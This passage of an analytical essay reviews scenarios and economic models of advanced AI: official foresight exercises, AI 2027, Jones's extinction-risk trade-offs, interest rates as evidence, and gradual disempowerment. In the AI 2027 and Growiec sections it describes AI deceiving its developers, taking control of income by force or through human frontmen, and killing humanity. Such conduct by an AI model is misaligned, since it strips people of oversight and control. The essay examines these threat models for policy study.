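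The Department of Health and Social Care has adapted the British scenarios. It assumed that AI would be highly capable and used only the last three futures, because it wanted to know how the health system would deploy and govern such AI. It interviewed clinicians, regulators and people from the AI sector about whether these futures were credible and what risks they would bring. These changes made the exercise more relevant to hospitals, but they left out the futures in which AI progress slows. A health service that trained fewer doctors because it expected capable AI would be in the most trouble in Slow Burn.

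### The OECD's four rates of progress

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has studied AI capabilities in more detail but left aside their economic effects. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) uses a literature review, expert interviews and extrapolated trends to develop four scenarios.

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | What people still provide |
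|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Tasks that take a person hours, with unreliable results | Detailed instructions, context and review |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take hours or days | Clear tasks and checks on important decisions |
| Progress continues | Many professional digital tasks that take a month | General direction and limits |
| Progress accelerates | Cognitive tasks at or above human level, including setting and revising strategy | Collaboration where necessary |

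Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities for their four scenarios. They say the evidence can't rule any of them out, and the experts they consulted had little confidence in their own ability to predict progress. Their range extends to slower progress than the British one, which has no scenario in which AI stops improving. They used information up to October 2025. AI has improved since then, so progress could still stall, but it would do so at a higher level of capability.

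The scenario of continued progress may require slower progress than the current trend. The Government Office for Science cites METR's finding that in February 2026 the leading models could complete software tasks of about 12 hours with 50 percent success. A working month is about 160 hours, which is 3.7 doublings away. If each doubling took seven months, AI would reach month-long tasks in the spring of 2028. That would leave more than two years to raise the success rate and extend the ability to messier work than software, which may be the harder part.

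Hobbs and colleagues score AI separately on nine abilities, from language and creativity to physical manipulation. They describe two variants of each scenario, one in which AI is good only at digital work and one in which it is forgetful. These variants allow for uneven progress, unlike the scenarios in the survey by Karger and colleagues. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* notes that the scenarios by Hobbs and colleagues contributed to the safety assessment in the International AI Safety Report 2026, so they have been used to assess risk as well as to plan.

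### The Dallas Fed's chart

In *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* (2025), Wynne and Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas plot American GDP per person from 1870 to 2024, which grew by about 1.9 percent a year through two world wars and the Great Depression. They extend the chart to 2050 with four scenarios. The first continues the trend, and the second adds 0.3 percentage points a year for a decade because of AI. The third is a "benign" singularity, in which machines produce everything and scarcity ends, and the fourth is a singularity in which machines exterminate people.

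The chart attracted attention because, as Thornhill remarked in *Who's right about AI*, central banks rarely consider the economic effects of extinction. Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, objects that neither extreme line is based on a model or regression. He is right, so we can't use the lines to estimate when a singularity might happen or how fast output would change. Wynne and Derr call both lines hypothetical and say there is little empirical evidence for giving them much weight. But there might be little such evidence for an unprecedented event even if it were likely.

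The gap between the chart's lines is a bigger problem. An extra 0.3 points of growth a year for ten years makes people about 3 percent richer, which Wynne and Derr describe as "not trivial but not earth shattering either". That figure is the low end of a Goldman Sachs range with a median of 1.5 points and a high of 3, which would make people about 16 and 34 percent richer. The chart leaves out both and goes straight from a 3 percent gain to the end of scarcity, so it omits most of the outcomes that economists argue about. The extinction line is also odd, because GDP per person is undefined when there are no people.

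### Workshops and the choice of policy

Workshops let people with different expertise work through the same scenarios. Threshold 2030, a conference in Boston in October 2024, brought together 30 economists, policy experts and forecasters. According to the conference report, participants received three scenarios, ranging from modest improvements in AI to systems that surpass people at all cognitive work and can replace them in nearly every job. They first wrote their own accounts of each scenario, then worked on models of cause and effect, and finally made forecasts. Writing alone first was sensible because people who start with a discussion may all adopt the most confident speaker's view.

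The Windfall Trust and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies and civil society groups, held a workshop in Washington in July 2026 that used two scenarios, one slow and one fast. The Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* presents scenarios as a way for society to choose the future it wants. For that, policy has to affect the outcome, whereas the British scenarios deliberately hold British policy fixed.

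Scenario exercises can also show the effect of preparation by treating it as one of the critical uncertainties. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs* (2026) combines AI progress with workforce readiness to give four futures for jobs. This shows that the same AI can lead to different results. But a scenario with a well-prepared workforce assumes that training succeeded, so a government can't use it to find out whether its own training programme would work.

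### One detailed story: AI 2027

The Partnership on AI prefers discussing a concrete future to debating probabilities in the abstract. *AI 2027*, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is more concrete than any official exercise. It follows a fictional American company and its Chinese rival almost month by month. In late 2027 the story splits into two endings, depending on whether the Americans slow down after finding signs that their AI is deceiving them. AI eventually kills humanity if they race on, while if they slow down, people keep control of it, though very few of them hold most of the power.

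The scenario's main economic assumption is that AI speeds up AI research long before it transforms the rest of the economy. In the scenario, AI makes the leading company's algorithmic progress 50 percent faster by early 2026 and about fifty times faster by autumn 2027. These figures give particular values and dates to the feedback in the takeoff models. Physical production follows later, when superhuman AI directs the conversion of car factories to robot production about as fast as factories were converted in the Second World War. Regulation and slow adoption cause little delay in the scenario, whereas economists expect them to delay growth for years.

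In early 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the story, graded its predictions for 2025. It found that most of the qualitative predictions were on course but measurable quantities had progressed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. If everything continued at that pace, an event the story places in September 2027, 29 months after publication, would happen after about 45 months, around the start of 2029. The grading is limited as evidence because the group was judging its own work. Also, 2025 was the easiest year to predict, since it mostly required extending existing trends, while the disputed claims concern what happens after AI takes over research.

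### The cost of detail

Adding detail to a scenario can make it seem more probable when it actually makes it less so. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though relations could also be suspended without an invasion. The invasion supplies a cause, which makes the suspension easier to imagine.

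If each of the ten steps in a story has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent, whether or not the steps are independent. The probability can be much higher if early steps make later ones very likely. For example, it is about 50 percent if the first step has an 80 percent chance and each of the other nine has a 95 percent chance once its predecessors have happened. A critic who multiplies the probabilities of the steps in *AI 2027* therefore has to estimate how likely each step is given the earlier ones, since AI that can do all the work of programmers, for instance, makes further automation of research more likely.

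The 11 percent is also the probability of one exact sequence of events, and many others may lead to the same outcome. For example, AI could take over AI research without a close race with China, or in 2031 instead of 2027. A reader who rejects the scenario because it has too many steps still has to estimate how likely the outcome is by any route.

The official scenarios have the same problem. Take-Off combines an arms race, a misaligned system, mass unemployment and a partnership between the American government and its leading AI companies, so it is very unlikely to happen exactly as written. This matters little for a stress test, since a hospital can plan for the failure of a critical AI system without expecting the partnership to happen. But it would be a serious problem if officials read the whole narrative as a forecast, or dismissed every part because the combination was improbable.

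Defenders of detailed stories reply that explicit steps can be checked. A critic can point to the step she doubts, and anyone can later compare the dates with what happened, as the AI Futures Project did. The British scenarios are much harder to check, because the Government Office for Science expects the real future to include elements of all five, and almost any outcome in 2030 would fit that description. The Office does ask departments to decide what they would measure to know which future was approaching, and Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* gives the Federal Reserve similar advice. The scenarios would be easier to test if each came with a few dated indicators that the other four didn't share. For instance, a market correction in 2028 wouldn't be enough to identify Slow Burn, because Open Frontier also has one that year.

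## Extinction and loss of control in economic models

The Dallas Fed drew its extinction line without a model, and Korinek and colleagues left catastrophe out of their 2026 scenarios. Charles Jones, who helped build those scenarios, had earlier modelled how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), a working paper published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, treats the problem as a choice of how long to use a dangerous technology.

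### How long to run a dangerous technology

Suppose that advanced AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g, but each year of use brings a chance δ of human extinction. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the probability that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount for ever. If death has a value of zero, the best T is the one that maximises

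e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

where u is utility, a measure of how good life is at a given level of consumption.

One more year of AI raises consumption by a fraction g but brings a chance δ of losing everything. It is worthwhile as long as

δ × v < g, where v = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

Here u′(c) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption, so v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is typically valued at $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6. If AI brings growth of 10 percent a year, using it at all is worthwhile only when the yearly risk is below 10/6, or about 1.7 percent.

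As people get richer, an extra purchase matters less to them and v rises. They should stop using the AI when v reaches g/δ. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to utility, and v = 6 + ln(c/c₀). If growth g is 10 percent and the yearly risk δ is 1 percent, g/δ is 10, so they should stop when ln(c/c₀) reaches 4. That happens after 40 years, when consumption is about 55 times its starting level. The probability of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67 percent, so the best choice in this model includes a one-in-three chance of extinction.

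Jones made up the 1 percent annual risk as an illustration, and the answer is very sensitive to it. At 2 percent a year, the best choice is never to start running the AI. Even at 1 percent, expected utility rises from 6 to 6.55 in the first 20 years, but only to 6.70 after 40. Stopping after 20 years would secure almost four fifths of the gain with an 18 percent risk of extinction instead of 33 percent, which weakens the case for running the AI for the full 40.

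### Diminishing returns and longer lives

Economists often assume that extra consumption loses its value faster than logarithmic utility implies. In the standard formula, the parameter γ sets how fast, and logarithmic utility corresponds to a γ of 1. If γ is 2, utility in Jones's model is 7 − c₀/c, which is 6 today and stays below 7 however rich people become. With the yearly risk still at 1 percent, the results are as follows.

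| γ | Consumption, as a multiple of today's | Years of use | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

People with different incomes would also disagree about the gamble. If γ is 2, someone with half the average consumption has a v of 2.5 and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4 percent for growth of 10 percent. Someone with twice the average has a v of 13 and would accept only 0.8 percent. The decision affects everyone, but the people now making it are mostly at rich companies in rich countries.

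A more detailed version of the model compares adopting AI, which carries a one-time risk of extinction, with ordinary growth of 2 percent a year. The next table shows the largest extinction risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
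| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

When γ is 2, infinite consumption raises utility only from 6 to 7. That gain would justify a risk of 1/7, or about 14 percent, if consumption would otherwise stay the same. But ordinary growth would provide half of the gain anyway, which reduces the acceptable risk to about 7 percent.

Longer lives matter much more. In the last two columns, AI halves the death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, so people can reasonably accept some risk of dying from AI in exchange for a lower risk of dying from cancer.

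Giving more weight to the future strengthens whichever side of this trade is larger. When γ is 2 and consumption becomes infinite, the added weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent if AI doesn't extend lives, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if AI does. Jones explains the increase with a simpler case. If the same number of people are born each year and live twice as long, the population doubles, so someone who adds up everybody's wellbeing would accept a risk of up to 50 percent.

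These high figures depend on treating a larger population as a benefit and on assuming that only this AI, adopted now, could extend lives. If ordinary medicine would achieve the same gains a century later, the acceptable risk would be lower, just as ordinary growth lowers it in the infinite-consumption case. The model also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, though Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse.

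He also leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. The blog post *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds a pause to the model. Its author later found an error in the code, and in the corrected version, pausing first is the best choice in some cases.

### How much to spend on safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes the development of AI as given and asks how much reducing its existential risk would be worth. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP when the disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk lies a decade or two ahead, avoiding it is worth 5 to 10 percent of income a year.

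That is the value of removing the whole risk, and safety spending may not work very well. In the main version of the model, there is a 1 percent chance of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. When he varies the inputs in 10 million simulations, the best level of spending averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is zero in about a third of the simulations, mostly because the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

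The 15.8 percent figure is inconsistent with the paper's value of life. Over ten years, it adds up to 1.58 years of consumption, or about $88,000 per person at the paper's $56,000 a year. But if a life is worth $10 million, lowering the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000. The model treats the decade as one period but measures the value of life in single years of consumption, so it seems to count ten years of forgone consumption as one.

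With that corrected, the same equations give very different results.

| Assumption | Best spending, as published | Best spending, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 1% risk, future generations don't count | 15.8% of GDP | 0 |
| 1% risk, one future generation counts | 29.5% | about 2.7% |
| 5% risk, future generations don't count | | 8.3% |

Spending to reduce existential risk from AI becomes worthwhile for purely selfish reasons when the risk is about 2.4 percent. In a survey that Jones cites, AI researchers' median estimate of that risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. The case for large spending therefore holds if the researchers are right, but not at the cautious 1 percent that Jones chose to make his argument more convincing.

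Stanford GSB (2026) quotes Jones as saying "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". That could still be true, since the first safety projects may be much more effective per dollar than the model assumes. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on prevention, even without giving special weight to people in the distant future.

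### Adopting slowly

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman consider disasters short of extinction in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). They find that if adoption is irreversible, society should adopt the technology gradually and learn about its harms along the way.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a technology has an 80 percent chance of being safe and bringing benefits of 10, and a 20 percent chance of causing harm of 30. Adopting it everywhere at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2. If waiting a year reduces the benefit by 1 but reveals whether the technology is safe, waiting is worth 0.8 × 9, or 7.2. For a company that would bear only a tenth of the harm, adopting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3, or 7.4, so it won't wait. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* notes that the argument for gradual adoption applies when those who cause the harm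 don't bear all of it.

This reasoning works less well for extinction, because nobody can learn from it afterwards. Slow adoption helps only if a dangerous system first causes smaller failures, or if researchers can find the danger in tests. Yudkowsky doubts that good behaviour in tests would continue once a system became far more capable.

There is also an economic argument for going faster. As Jones reports, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell suggest that humanity may be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to face serious risks but too poor to spend enough on preventing them. As people get richer, they value their lives more relative to consumption. Growth therefore eventually makes them willing to pay for safety, so it may be best to get through the dangerous period quickly. Whether this applies to AI depends on where the risk comes from. Delay adds to the risk if every year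 at today's level of technology carries some, but it gives researchers more time if the risk comes from building a particular system before anyone knows how to control it.

### Interest rates as evidence

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose using long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, to find out what investors expect from AI. As noted in relation to GATE, people who expect to be much richer lend only at high interest rates. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save, so investors who expected extinction would also push rates up.

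In the simplest model,

real interest rate = ρ + g/σ.

Here g is the growth of consumption, σ measures how willing people are to vary their consumption over time, and ρ combines impatience with the yearly risk of death. If σ is 1 and ρ is 1 percent, growth of 1 percent a year gives a real interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. An extinction risk of 5 percent a year would raise ρ, and therefore the real interest rate, by about 5 percentage points. Share prices are harder to interpret because growth raises both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them.

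Chow and colleagues test the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and forecasts of growth and inflation for 89 countries. They find that real rates are higher when forecasters expect faster growth over the next ten years, and that higher rates have tended to precede faster growth. Their main regressions leave out cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, so that unusual periods don't distort the results. The results are therefore good evidence about small changes in expected growth, but applying them to growth of 30 percent means extrapolating far beyond the data.

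In an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow and colleagues pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) used the rates of 10 May 2023 as evidence against AGI within 20 years. The one-year rate of 1.2 percent is weak evidence for this, since it mainly reflects what investors expect over the next year. The 30-year rate of 1.6 percent is more relevant.

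But even a 30-year rate would barely change with a moderate chance of transformative AI. The following table uses the simple model with σ = 1 and ρ = 1 percent before adding any extinction risk. In the middle column, growth stays at 1 percent for 20 years and may then rise to 30 percent for the last ten. In the last column, growth stays at 1 percent but humanity may die out within the 30 years.

| Investors' estimate of the probability | 30-year real rate if they expect explosive growth | 30-year real rate if they expect extinction |
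|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| 90% | 8.2% | 10.1% |

A bond is worth most to investors in futures where they survive and still need the money. These are the futures without explosive growth, and they largely determine the bond's price unless investors consider them very unlikely. Low rates are evidence that investors don't confidently expect transformative AI, but they are consistent with a 10 percent chance of it. The rates of May 2023 predate most of the AI investment boom, so they don't show what investors believe in 2026. If long-term real rates have risen since then, the cause could be expectations of transformative AI, but it could also be government borrowing or the cost of building data centres.

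Faster growth might also not raise interest rates. People might still want more money in a rich future if AI created many new things worth buying, or if they cared mainly about being richer than their neighbours. Neither possibility affects the prediction for extinction. Uncertainty can also lower rates, because people who fear that AI will take their wages may save more, even if they expect the economy to boom.

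Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has found that transformative AI could either raise or lower interest rates. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), he assumes that richer households will control more of the AI workforce when it arrives. Households therefore compete to build up wealth beforehand, which raises the one-year interest rate to 10–16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without this competition. In his later paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, but the rate on safe assets falls almost to zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 percent to more than 20 percent. If both results are possible, a low rate on government bonds is weak evidence against transformative AI, and the gap between safe and risky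 returns may be more informative.

### When income and influence pass to AI systems

Humanity could also survive but lose control of the economy. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) include this possibility in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a survey of taxes and transfers. In their model, machines eventually do all essential work and almost all income goes to the owners of physical capital, such as computers and robots. They therefore favour giving everyone a share of capital, or taxing capital to fund a basic income. Those policies can work only if people or their governments still control the capital.

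In what the paper calls a dual human-TAI (transformative AI) economy, AI systems decide how to use the income they earn. Managers might give them this authority because companies with faster, more autonomous systems win customers, or the systems might take it by force. They could act through legal rights of their own, through human frontmen, or illegally. If they respect human property, people and AI systems both accumulate capital, but the AI systems' share approaches 100 percent because they can expand much faster.

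This could happen while people grow richer. Suppose AI systems start with 1 percent of all capital and increase it by 20 percent a year, while human-owned capital grows by 2 percent. The AI systems own half of all capital after about 28 years, by which time human wealth has risen by about three quarters. Hanson expected something similar with ems, with human wealth growing as its share of the total shrinks. Growiec and colleagues point out that income paid to AI systems affects inequality among a country's people in the same way as income paid to foreigners, because none of the country's people receive it. Measured inequality among humans could therefore fall even as their share of the economy shrank.

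The arrangement may not last, because both economies would need energy, land and minerals. If the AI systems stopped respecting human property, they could set human incomes at any level, including zero, and no tax policy would matter. The paper doesn't estimate how likely this is. It assumes that AI systems gain control of income and works out the consequences, so the argument depends on how they would gain that control.

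*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies and governments serve people partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to human wishes, and people have less power to make them. Each step can make sense for whoever takes it. A company that leaves decisions to AI may outcompete one that waits for human approval, and a government that raises most of its revenue from data centres depends less on its citizens' consent. People could lose control this way even if no AI plans a takeover and no single system dominates.

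States funded by oil revenue are a rough comparison. Many are autocracies, which fits the argument, but Norway already had strong institutions when it found oil and remained a democracy. This suggests that countries should settle who owns and governs AI before their governments stop needing workers' taxes. The comparison doesn't show whether strong institutions would withstand AI systems that were better than people at both politics and production.

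O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, blame the pursuit of economic growth for the risks of advanced AI. They argue that competition and profit reward speed over safety, and that an AI developed in an economy devoted to endless growth might learn to pursue growth at humanity's expense. They recommend limiting resource use and favoring AI tools over AI that acts on its own. The point about incentives is convincing, since a company that delays a product for safety may lose business to one that doesn't. But slower growth wouldn't remove the military reasons for developing AI quickly, and an economy that stopped growing would have less to spend on safety.

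### GDP as a warning sign

In the slow takeoff Christiano expects, rapid growth would give some warning. Yudkowsky objects that growth could look ordinary until a catastrophe. An AI might take control before it has sold much, and regulation could keep existing AI from changing large industries such as housing and medicine.

Even a project that did sell its work could go unnoticed for months. Suppose its output equals 0.1 percent of GDP and doubles every month. After three months it has added 0.7 percent to GDP, which is hard to distinguish from a good quarter. After six months it has added 6.3 percent, and after ten months it has doubled the economy. Governments publish the first estimate of a quarter's GDP weeks after the quarter ends, so officials might have only a few months between the first clear sign and the point when the project's output matched that of the rest of the economy.

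Rapid growth would therefore be a good reason for concern, but ordinary growth is little reassurance. Several years of ordinary growth would be evidence that the most dangerous systems are still some way off if Christiano is right, but almost no evidence of that if Yudkowsky is right. A government can't use GDP to tell in time which of them is right, because their forecasts differ mainly for the last years before the danger arrives.

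GDP would also not show a gradual loss of control. In the dual economy that Growiec and colleagues describe, output grows faster than ever, and national accounts would record that growth as success no matter who decided how to use the output. To detect the loss of control, governments would have to track how much income and capital people still control and how many important decisions people could still reverse.
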